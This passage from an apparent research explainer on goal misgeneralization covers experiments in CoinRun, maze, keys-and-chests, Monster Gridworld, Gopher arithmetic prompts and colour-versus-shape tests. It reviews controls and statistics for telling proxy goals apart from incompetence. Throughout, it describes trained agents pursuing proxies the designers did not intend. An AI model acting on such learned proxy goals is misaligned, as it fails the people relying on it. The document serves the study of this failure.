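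Hilton also suggested that the analysis could have missed a coin feature that still affected the estimate. The investigators had used the changed levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effects, so a coin feature whose effect had weakened on those levels might not have been chosen. They could check this by choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their effects on the changed ones.

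In CoinRun, the agent generally doesn't go after the moved coin, but it's less clear how well it recognizes coins. This matters because Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The maze offers better evidence on this point.

### The cheese in the corner

In the Procgen maze, a mouse normally has to find cheese in a random location. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested them with the cheese placed at random. The agents ignored it and went to the corner. The intended goal is again a visible object, and the proxy is a position.

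A maze makes it easier to rule out the agent reaching the cheese by accident. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and the corner often share their first steps and then split. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) call the square where the paths split the decision square. They discarded mazes without one, because the agent doesn't have to choose there. This serves a similar purpose to the invisible coin, since an agent that takes the direct path to the corner won't run into the cheese on the way.

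Mini and colleagues examined 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was placed at random inside a square region in the top right corner, and the region's size ranged from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 across the networks. The networks trained with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares, which fits the original result.

The network trained with the 5 × 5 region behaved in a more complicated way. Mini and colleagues tested it in 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the others it often went to the corner, and sometimes to neither place.

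The choice wasn't simply random. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was less likely to get the cheese when these distances were larger. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that cared only about getting the cheese quickly would ignore the straight-line distance, since walls can make nearby cheese take many steps to reach. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing the cheese close by triggers the agent's pursuit of it.

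They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. If so, the result of a diagnostic shift can depend on how far the experimenter moves the target. This agent might seem to have learned the intended goal when the cheese is only a few squares outside the training region, but seem to be seeking the corner when the cheese is far away. A good test should use a range of distances and report the results for each. The same could be true of CoinRun, where a preference that appears only when the coin is close might not show up in a single average.

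Mini and colleagues also checked whether the network registers where the cheese is. In a middle layer, they found 11 of 128 channels that track its location. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. So the network holds information about the cheese's location and uses it, even though the agent sometimes goes to the corner instead. A general inability to see the cheese is therefore a poor explanation of this agent's failure.

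A newer experiment shows the importance of variety in training. In *DistShift*, a small grid with lava, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava is always in the same place. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that solved this grid but had not learned the general task. The test moved both the goal and the lava. The result shows that something failed to carry over, but it is weak evidence about the agent's goal, because the agent may have memorized a route and moving the lava gives it a second way to fail. Moving only the goal would make the result easier to interpret.

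Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with some randomly placed coins, and Armstrong and colleagues built a different agent, ACE, to overcome the failure. A later section covers both. The table lists alternative explanations for the original results and the controls that test them.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has lost its skills | Test it with the coin in its usual place, and check whether it still avoids obstacles when the coin moves | It still reaches the end and dodges monsters |
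| The agent is after coins, since it collects many of them | Make the coin invisible | Reward nearly identical for Shah and colleagues; fewer misses than the baseline for Langosco and colleagues |
| Any policy that moves right would collect as many coins | Run a script that moves right | 55.50%, against 59.13% for the trained agent; better survival could explain the gap |
| The failure comes from one unlucky run or one group's code | Use more seeds, another algorithm and another group's network | The same failure each time |
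| The agent is heading for the end wall | Make the wall permeable | It runs through in all 114 cases |
| The critic values the coin even though the actor ignores it | Compare value estimates with and without a coin, on 950 images | No discernible effect of the coin; much higher estimates at the end of the level |
| The agent finds the cheese only because it is on the way to the corner | Keep only mazes where the two paths split | The agent trained on the 5 × 5 region still reaches it in 71.4% |
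| The agent chooses between cheese and corner at random | Predict its choice from distances in the maze | 82.4% correct, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese" |
| The agent can't see the target | Swap in internal activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | The likeliest action changes in 40% of mazes, against 11% when the cheese is in the same place; still unclear for CoinRun |

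## Changing the numbers of keys and chests

Researchers can move a coin to change where the reward is. They can also keep a game's rules and kinds of objects the same and change only how many of each object there are, which can make a useful habit wasteful.

### Keys as a proxy for chests

In the maze game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, keys and chests are scattered around a maze. An agent adds a key to its inventory by moving onto it, and opens a chest by moving onto it while holding a key. Opening a chest uses up one key. The agent gets a reward for opening a chest but not for picking up a key.

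Barnett suggested training agents in mazes with many more chests than keys. An agent can do well there by going from key to key, because it will nearly always run into a chest on the way. He expected the agent to keep collecting keys in a maze where keys were plentiful and chests were rare.

Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, another Procgen game. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and their test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally, instead of opening the remaining chests, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

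Moving toward the display fits a goal of collecting keys, since an agent whose only goal was to open chests would have no reason to go there. But the agent was also mistaking a picture of a key it already held for a key in the maze, which looks more like a failure of perception. It may rarely have seen a full display in training, because there were so many chests that it would have used most keys soon after finding them.

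Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This fits their expectation that learners favour proxies that give reward more often than the intended goal does, but they didn't test that explanation here.

They also found that the agent's average return was much lower in the test levels than in training. But even a perfect agent might get a lower return in the test levels, because rare chests tend to be further away. To measure the failure properly, we need to compare the agent's return with the best possible return in each level.

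### What a needless key costs

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a version of the game in which researchers can calculate this. A mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as possible, or after 128 steps.

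With k keys and c chests, the mouse can open at most min(k, c) chests, which is 3 in both kinds of level. In an ordinary level it needs all three keys, so collecting every key barely slows it down. In a test level it needs only three of the ten keys, and collecting each of the other seven can require a detour. A mouse that wants keys also has a reason to leave the last chest closed for as long as possible, because opening it ends the episode.

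If the mouse opens chests at steps s₁, s₂ and s₃, its return is

γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + γ^(s₃−1), with γ = 0.999.

Suppose an efficient mouse opens the three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, for a return of about 2.89. The table shows what happens if it first makes seven detours to collect the other keys.

| Length of each detour | Chests opened at steps | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detours | 20, 40, 60 | 2.89 | – |
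| 8 steps | 76, 96, 116 | 2.73 | 5% |
| 12 steps | 104, 124 (the third would be at 144) | 1.79 | 38% |

The time limit causes most of the loss in return. Discounting removes at most about 12% of a chest's value within 128 steps, but a chest that the mouse doesn't reach in time adds nothing to the return. With no discounting and no time limit, a mouse could collect every key first and still get the full return, so its return would not reveal this habit.

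Even in ordinary levels, the order in which the mouse collects things matters a little. Suppose a chest is right beside the first key. If the mouse fetches the other two keys first and so opens the chest 30 steps later, it loses about 3% of the chest's value. Training therefore slightly penalizes collecting all the keys first, and the researchers call these levels "approximately" non-distinguishing. The test levels vary too. If all ten keys lie on the shortest route through the chests, collecting them takes no extra steps. Walls can also cut off some of the keys or chests.

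To find the best possible return in a level, a program checks every plan that could be optimal. In an ordinary level, there are 6 orders in which to collect the three keys, 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose and order three chests, and 5 ways to interleave the keys and chests so that the mouse never arrives at a chest without a key. That makes 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 plans. The program adds up the shortest distances along each plan, ignores any chest reached after step 128, and picks the plan with the highest return. A test level swaps the numbers of keys and chests, so it has the same number of plans. The researchers use the best return to calculate the mouse's regret, which allows for how hard the level is.

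### How this differs from moving a coin

The mouse needs a key to open a chest, whereas an agent in CoinRun can collect the coin without touching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues call key collecting an instrumental goal, because it is useful only as a step towards the intended goal. Picking up a key is therefore not a sign of a problem. It is evidence of one only when the mouse goes out of its way to get keys it can't use.

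The proxy also matches the intended goal less closely in training than it does in CoinRun, where reaching the end of a training level always meant reaching the coin. A mouse that goes for keys loses a little return even in training, as the example of the chest beside the first key shows. Failure at test time is also less clear-cut than in CoinRun, where the agent either gets the coin or misses it. A mouse that collects too many keys may still open all three chests, but take longer to do so.

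Changing the numbers also makes the task harder, while moving the coin doesn't necessarily do so. With ten chests in the maze, a mouse will often come across one by chance. With three, it has to travel to particular squares, which it may have had little practice doing in training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a result that supports this concern. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did not do well on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. A goal of collecting keys would not explain this well, because every key is useful in those levels. The agents had always had plenty of keys, so they probably never became good at finding scarce ones. If changing from plentiful to scarce keys can reduce skill, the reverse change might too.

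### Separating over-collecting from incompetence

The researchers used two checks to rule out incompetence. First, they tested the agents on ordinary levels, where all of them did well except those that had never trained on such levels. Second, they recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried during the test levels. The mouse can open at most three chests, so it has no use for more than three keys. The agents that earned low returns in the test levels also tended to carry more keys, so they could still navigate well enough to collect them. They could also see the chests, because the agent's observation covers the whole maze.

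A weakness of the inventory check is that, with ten keys and only three chests in the maze, a mouse that wandered at random would also tend to pick up more keys than it could use. Its poor score on ordinary levels would show that it was not competent. But neither check identifies a mouse that is good at reaching keys and bad at reaching rare chests. Such a mouse might fill its inventory because it keeps failing to reach a chest.

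A test with 3 keys and 3 chests would help because it would keep chests as rare as in the test levels but leave no spare keys to collect. The table shows the results we would expect from four kinds of mouse.

| Mouse | 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 keys, 3 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Spare keys in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens chests as fast as it can | High return | High return | High return | Only those on its way |
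| Collects every key first | High return | Fairly high return | Lower return | Many, with detours |
| Is poor at reaching rare chests | High return | Low return | Low return | Possibly many |
| Wanders at random | Low return | Low return | Low return | Possibly many |

"High" here means close to the best possible return in that level, since the best return itself differs from level to level.

Barnett also suggested comparing the trained agent's routes with those of two agents written by hand, one to collect keys and the other to open chests, each as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent's routes looked more like the key collector's, this would be better evidence that it pursues keys than a low score, because an incompetent agent's routes should look like neither. The list of 21,600 plans already supplies the chest opener's routes.

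### Collecting shields after the monsters have gone

In a game that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld, the agent itself changes the numbers of monsters and shields as it plays. The game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 by 14 grid. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it runs into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't simply outrun them. Its best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters left, and then on apples.

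The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on the shortest episodes had hardly ever seen a grid without them. During testing, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Their behaviour changed somewhat once the monsters were gone, so the learned goal seems to lie between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters".

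An agent heading for an apple will sometimes step on a shield by accident. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers ran an agent that moved at random, which served much the same purpose as the invisible coin in CoinRun. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at about the random agent's rate, while those trained on 25 steps kept picking them up at a higher rate.

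Incompetence is a less likely explanation here than in the key game. Apples and shields lie in the same open grid, and the agent collects either by moving onto its square, so an agent that can reach shields should be able to reach apples. The agents also got some evidence against the proxy during the short training episodes, where they earned points for eating apples but never for picking up shields. This was evidently not enough to make them stop pursuing shields altogether.

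Retraining with longer episodes removed the failure without changing the reward. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater variety of situations, because 100 steps is long enough for an agent to destroy the monsters and learn what to do next. But longer episodes also give an agent more time to benefit from destroying a monster, which could affect how it values shields. Training on 25-step episodes, some of which start without monsters, would distinguish between the two explanations.

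The intermediate result also has two possible explanations. Every agent trained on 25 steps might have moderately preferred shields, or some might have learned the intended goal while others always preferred shields. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the results of the other eight over 100 test episodes each, so the average would look the same in both cases.

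### Asking for the value of 6

Changing the numbers can also expose a proxy in a language model, without reinforcement learning. In the same 2022 work, Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it a prompt with ten example conversations in which a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each letter, then gives the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns.

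The researchers then gave the model expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each case. They measured how likely the model was to continue with a question and with an answer. It generalized correctly to one and three unknowns, but it produced needless questions when there were no unknowns. When the user asked for 6 + 2, the model responded "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6" it gave the correct answer, 8.

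The user's reply added no information, so the model could presumably have done the sum without it. Its arithmetic wasn't always reliable (in another conversation it gave −4 as the value of 6 + u when u was −4), but that wouldn't explain why it requested the value of a number. The instructions at the start of the prompt also covered this case, describing a computer that handles expressions with "zero or more" unknowns and gives the answer once it has every value.

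Testing several numbers of unknowns helped to identify the proxy. A model that had learned to ask exactly two questions would have failed with one unknown and with three, but this model failed only with zero, when it didn't need to ask anything. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, which fits all the results. If they had tested only one and three unknowns, they would have found no failure.

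"Goal" is less clearly the best word for what the model learned. The computer's first reply was a question in all ten examples, and the model may just have continued the pattern. Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal covers this case too. Adding one or two sums without unknowns to the prompt would be an easy way to test how firmly the habit holds, since it requires no retraining.

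## Setting two cues against each other over many training runs

In the coin, cheese and chest tests, the object that earned reward in training was still there at test time, so researchers could use the training reward to score the agent's behaviour. They can also replace that object with two others, each sharing a different feature with it. The agent's choice then shows which feature it follows when it can't follow both.

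### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the Procgen maze to reach a yellow diagonal line. The line could be anywhere, so the agent couldn't use location as a proxy. They then tested the agent in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, both placed at random. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. Excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, it took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

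Neither choice is wrong until the designers say which feature they meant. The training reward was for reaching a yellow line, and the test mazes contain none. If the designers wanted lines, an agent that goes to the gem has the wrong goal. If they wanted yellow things, it has the right one. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only on the condition that the agent was meant to collect lines. (A more capable agent might work out for itself what the designers meant, an argument that a later section covers.)

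Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in the comparison when they tried to reproduce it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared from the small image about half the time, and the gem about 20% of the time. When they were visible, they took up only one to four pixels, too few to show much of their shape.

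Missing lines probably don't explain the whole result. If the agent always took the gem when the line was invisible and chose at random otherwise, it would take the gem in about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of mazes, well below 89%, and in fewer still if we allow for invisible gems.

### Retraining the agent 100 times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with clearly visible objects in pure colours. It had no dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

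They measured preference as the share of test levels in which the agent reaches a given object first, and capability as the average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Using both measures distinguishes a skilled but indifferent agent, which takes the gem half the time in 4 steps, from one that takes it half the time in 96 steps and may just be wandering.

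The researchers used an invisible object, much like the invisible coin in CoinRun, to measure how often an agent picks something up by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. One of their agents reached the gem first 81% of the time, in 4 steps on average, which is about a full preference. A score well above 80% suggests that the agent is also avoiding the other object. Some agents trained on red lines scored this high when the alternative was a blue or green line, perhaps because they treated those lines as walls.

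The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which also determined the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and repeated the test with lines of other colours.

| Choice | Results across the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Most were skilled and strongly preferred the gem; several were skilled but had no preference |
| Green line or yellow gem | Most were skilled; many preferred the line and others the gem |
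| Blue line or yellow gem | They preferred the gem, but some lost skill |

With a red line, the 2022 result held for most seeds. With a green line, many of the same agents seemed to follow shape more than colour. A designer who wanted agents to seek lines would have found the intended goal in some of these agents and a proxy in others, although their training differed only in the seed.

### How the agents detect yellow

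The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has high values in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid and will earn the same reward either way.

On a black background, a green line looks the same as a yellow one in the green grid, while a red line doesn't appear there at all. So an agent that relies on the green grid should prefer a green line to a yellow gem, but a yellow gem to a red line. An agent that relies on the red grid should prefer a red line to a yellow gem, but a yellow gem to a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that much of the apparent choice between colour and shape comes from which grid the agent happens to rely on.

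They suspected that red and green lines gave different results because the mazes' background textures were uneven across the three colours. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly between them, and many had no strong preference. The more an agent preferred green lines to red ones, the more it tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

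That leaves a good deal unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape too. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the line. They expected no misgeneralization, because the agents had no choice of grid. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly between them, and the researchers couldn't say why.

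### Why more test episodes can't replace more training runs

Testing one agent many times measures that agent precisely, but gives little information about what its training setup tends to produce. Suppose half of all seeds produce agents that take the gem 80% of the time, and the other half produce agents that take it 20% of the time. The average for the setup is 50%, but a researcher who trains only one agent will measure something near 80% or 20%, however many times they test it.

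If K is the number of agents and n is the number of test episodes for each, the standard error of the estimated average, in percentage points, is

√(900/K + 1600/(Kn)).

The 900 is the variance between agents, since each agent is 30 points from the average (30² = 900). The 1600 is the variance between episodes for one agent (80 × 20 = 1600). Running more episodes per agent shrinks only the second term.

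| Agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |

Langosco and colleagues used several seeds and report that the behaviour was consistent across them, but a few agents aren't enough to rule out a common exception. If five agents all took the gem, up to about 45% of training runs might still produce an agent that does something else. At that rate, the probability that all five would take the gem is 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

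Detecting rare outcomes takes far more runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found only one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such an agent turns up once in 500 runs, a researcher who trains 100 agents has an 82% chance of seeing none. The researchers searched a large set of measurements for oddities, so they were likely to find some. But a strong preference over 1,000 levels is not a fluke of testing, even though we can't tell from one agent how common such agents are.

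### A setup that favours shape

Brown and Young got the opposite result on colour and shape. They trained agents to reach objects such as red crosses and blue rings, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but diamonds were an exception. In the model they fitted to the choices, crosses had a strength of 8.9 and rings and plusses 6.1, while diamonds had 3.5, below blue (4.8) and red (4.5).

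Differences between the setups could explain this. Brown and Young drew each object at 16 × 16 pixels, so its shape was much easier to see than in the 2022 maze. Their red and blue objects also each used a single colour grid, which avoided the ambiguity of yellow. The preference for colour therefore seems specific to a particular combination of images, objects and network.

Testing so many pairs also shows whether an agent's choices fit together. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted choices with the rule

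P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C about 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90% of pairs in the rest. This is good evidence that the agents had fairly stable preferences, although they had never had to choose between these objects in training.

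Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They argue that the many combinations of shape and colour serve a similar role to repeated seeds. This argument is reasonable for broad patterns, such as the influence of shape, but weaker for a claim about one particular training sequence.

### A partner that goes the wrong way

The sphere game from Shah and colleagues sets a partner's path against the agent's own reward. The agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by the Cultural General Intelligence Team. "Cultural transmission" here means learning from another player during an episode. The agent gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each incorrect one. The first sphere always counts as correct, and after a mistake the agent continues as if it had just entered its first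 sphere. An agent that follows an anti-expert through ten spheres gains 1 point for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, for a total of −8.

Copying the partner was very useful in training. The game rewards one order and its reverse, so with five spheres a random guess at the order has only a 1 in 12 chance of being right (2/4!). The partner sometimes left partway through an episode, so the agent also had to remember the route. Training also made the network predict the partner's position, but never rewarded the agent for following.

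The team had already run a forced-choice test, borrowed from studies of imitation in animals. Each task had two equally rewarding orders, and the expert demonstrated only one. The agent consistently chose the one it had seen, so it was using information from the expert and not just performing better because the expert was present. But because both orders earned the same reward, the test couldn't show whether the agent would stop copying when copying earned it less.

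When Shah and colleagues introduced an anti-expert, the agent kept copying it even though the agent could observe that this lost points. A likely explanation is that the partner had always been right in training, so losing a point while the partner was present usually meant that the agent had strayed from the partner's path, and never meant that the partner was wrong.

It is less clear that the agent could have found the right order by itself, because working out an order by trial and error is a different skill from navigating between spheres. Testing the agent without a partner would show whether it has that skill. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if it does.

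For each kind of partner, Shah and colleagues used 100 random seeds to run test episodes with an already trained agent. This makes the result reliable for that agent, but doesn't show how often the same training would produce a similar one.

### How far will the agent go for each cue?

A forced choice shows which cue wins, but not how much the agent depends on either. Researchers have raised the same problem with testing image classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that such a test may overlook other cues, such as colour, and may fail to separate a cue's prominence from the network's dependence on it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the network may still encode the losing cue, even if that cue doesn't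 determine its answer. Similarly, an agent that always chooses the gem might go straight to the red line if there were no gem.

A graded test gradually makes one option harder to reach. In the maze, we could move the gem further away and record how often the agent still chooses it. The table shows two imaginary agents that would make the same choices in an ordinary forced-choice test.

| Extra steps to reach the gem | Agent A takes the gem | Agent B takes the gem |
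|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 77% | 50% |
| 6 | 69% | 6% |
| 14 | 50% | Almost never |

Agent A will take about 14 extra steps to reach the gem before it becomes indifferent, and Agent B only 2. Moving the line instead would test whether the line affects an agent's behavior at all. An agent that doesn't pursue lines shouldn't make a detour for one, however close it is.

The best evidence from a trained agent comes from Mini and colleagues' study of a maze agent choosing between cheese and the top right corner. Peli, a member of the team, analysed the choices further and found that the agent's chance of getting the cheese changed fairly smoothly with distance. The team also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walking route to the cheese while keeping all the straight-line distances the same, which reliably made the agent less likely to head for the cheese.

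A longer route also gives an agent more chances to take a wrong turn, so it may reach the cheese less often even if its preference hasn't changed. In the edited mazes, the team avoided this problem by measuring the probability that the agent's first move at the fork was towards the cheese.

Peli's analysis also weakens Mini and colleagues' conclusion that straight-line distance to the cheese matters even after accounting for the number of steps. The two distances are correlated in most mazes, so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance didn't make the predictions worse. Peli now considers the evidence for this effect weak. The effect is also harder to test by hand, because mazes that change only the straight-line distance are difficult to make.

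## Retraining with more varied environments

When an agent ignores a coin that has been moved, the obvious possible cause is too little variety in its training levels. Researchers can test this by retraining the agent on more varied levels.

The most informative version resembles a dose-response experiment in medicine. It varies the share of distinguishing levels in training, or the size of the area where the target can appear, and measures how well the agents do on a fixed set of test levels. The reward rule, network, algorithm and number of training steps stay the same, and each setting needs several seeds. It also helps to include both extremes. Agents trained on no distinguishing levels should show the original failure, and agents trained only on distinguishing levels show how well this kind of agent can do on the test levels.

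Training in more varied environments also changes what the test measures. An agent that trained with a few randomly placed coins has already seen the kind of change the test makes, even if the test levels are new. The experiment therefore measures how many such examples an agent needs before it learns the intended goal.

### Random coins in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different shares of randomly placed coins, then tested them all on levels where every coin was placed randomly. With random coins in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 levels, if they trained on the usual 100,000), the agents ran past the coin to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. One reader of an early version of the results, from 2021, estimated that the 2% share had cut the failure to about a third.

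The same reader noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of random coins rose. Perhaps a few random coins are enough to teach an agent that running right doesn't always work, but not enough to make it good at anything more complicated. If so, the extra failures should disappear with more random coins or longer training.

This side effect makes the repair harder to measure. An agent that dies early never reaches the end without the coin, so it isn't counted as a goal failure. Suppose that goal failures fall from 30% to 10% of test levels while deaths rise from 5% to 15% (invented figures). The agent then collects the coin in 75% of levels instead of 65%, so half of the 20-point drop in goal failures comes from agents dying sooner. Langosco and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure on different sets of levels, so we can't tell from their figures whether this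 happened. The share of coins collected, compared with the invisible-coin baseline, would be a safer measure of the repair.

### Spreading the target over a wider area

Researchers can also let the target appear over a wider area in every training level. Shah and colleagues report that more varied training prevented the failure in their version of CoinRun. Their page *coinrun videos* shows randomly selected episodes of an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. In tests, the agent got the coin wherever it was placed and still dodged monsters and obstacles.

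The maze required more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random inside a square region in the top right corner, and varied the region's side length from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner had stopped perfectly predicting the cheese's position at much smaller sizes.

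A likely reason for the difference is the route each agent takes. Suppose an agent learns to head for the usual area and grab the target when it comes close. In CoinRun, an agent running right passes every part of the level, so this habit would get it most coins wherever they were placed. In the maze, an agent heading for the corner passes only a small part of the grid and would miss cheese elsewhere. The habit would also barely reduce the return in training, since with the cheese a few squares from the corner, even a 10-step detour would lower it by only about 1% at a discount factor of 0.999. This explanation fits Mini and colleagues' finding that a maze agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese, but nobody has tested it directly.

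The comparison also shows that variety can be much more useful in one training set than in another. In a 5 × 5 region, the cheese lies away from the exact corner in about 96% of levels, so the two goals differ in nearly every level. But an agent that starts by heading for the corner is seldom far from the cheese, so training barely penalizes it.

### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varies the share of distinguishing levels in training in finer steps, using three small grid games. Two of them, the maze with cheese in the corner and the game with keys and chests, appeared earlier. In the third, cheese on a dish, a mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese. The cheese is on the dish in ordinary levels and away from it in distinguishing levels. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes straight to an empty dish earns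 nothing.

The researchers trained agents on a mix of the two kinds of level, where α is the share of distinguishing levels. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and also used 0% and 100%. They tested every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of that generator's levels, so even a perfect mouse could not solve them all. The scores of the agents trained with α = 100% serve as the reference for success.

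Ordinary training, which the researchers call domain randomization, draws every batch of levels from the same fixed mixture. The table gives the share at which the failure stopped.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

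Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. This fits Theorem 1, under which a proxy-seeking policy can pass training when distinguishing levels are rare enough.

Even these small shares amount to many levels. The agents in the two cheese games trained for 200 million steps, in stretches of 128. If each stretch used a new level, a run included about 1.56 million levels. At a share of 1%, the mouse still mostly learned to go to the corner after meeting about 15,600 levels with the cheese elsewhere.

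A mouse with a firm corner habit may gain little from those levels. It earns nothing when it goes to the corner and stays there, but it can't learn from a zero return where it should have gone. For that, it has to come across the cheese by chance, and the stronger its habit, the less often this happens. Meanwhile, about 253 of the 256 levels in each batch reward the habit.

### Why 2% was enough in CoinRun

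The CoinRun result seems to conflict with the 10% that two of the grid games needed, partly because of how it has been reported. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says the 2% share prevented the failure, but Langosco and colleagues claim only a great improvement, and found that more random coins helped further. The two groups also scored their agents differently. One measured how often the agent missed the coin, and the other measured average return. Langosco and colleagues tried no share between 0% and 2%, so a smaller one might have worked about as well.

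The games also differ in how much the agent's behaviour has to change. If a CoinRun agent can get most coins by running right and grabbing what it passes, it has to change only slightly. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner has to learn to head somewhere else from the start.

The best evidence that such details matter comes from the dish game. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. The cheese has one grid, but in the main experiments the researchers gave the dish six identical ones to make it a stronger cue. When they retrained with a single grid for the dish, all the methods were somewhat robust, even with very few distinguishing levels. The extra grids made ordinary training much more prone to the failure. The rules, the reward and the mixture of levels hadn't changed, so the share of distinguishing levels needed depends partly on how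 strongly the proxy stands out in the agent's observations.

This makes it more surprising that the dish game needed only 1%, since its proxy was the one the researchers had made more conspicuous. The way episodes end may partly explain this. A mouse that reaches an empty dish always loses the whole reward, but one that reaches the corner can still wander off and find the cheese, so going to the corner is penalized less consistently.

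Longer training also helps, but not enough to replace variety. In the dish game, agents with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped failing when ordinary training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. These longer runs used only three seeds per setting, but the differences were large.

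A threshold of 2% or 10% therefore applies only to the combination of game, observations, algorithm and training length in which it was measured. It would be a mistake to assume that either percentage would be enough for another system.

### Selecting levels by regret

If levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy are rare, a program can search for them and replay them more often. As in the minimax theory, it looks for levels with high regret.

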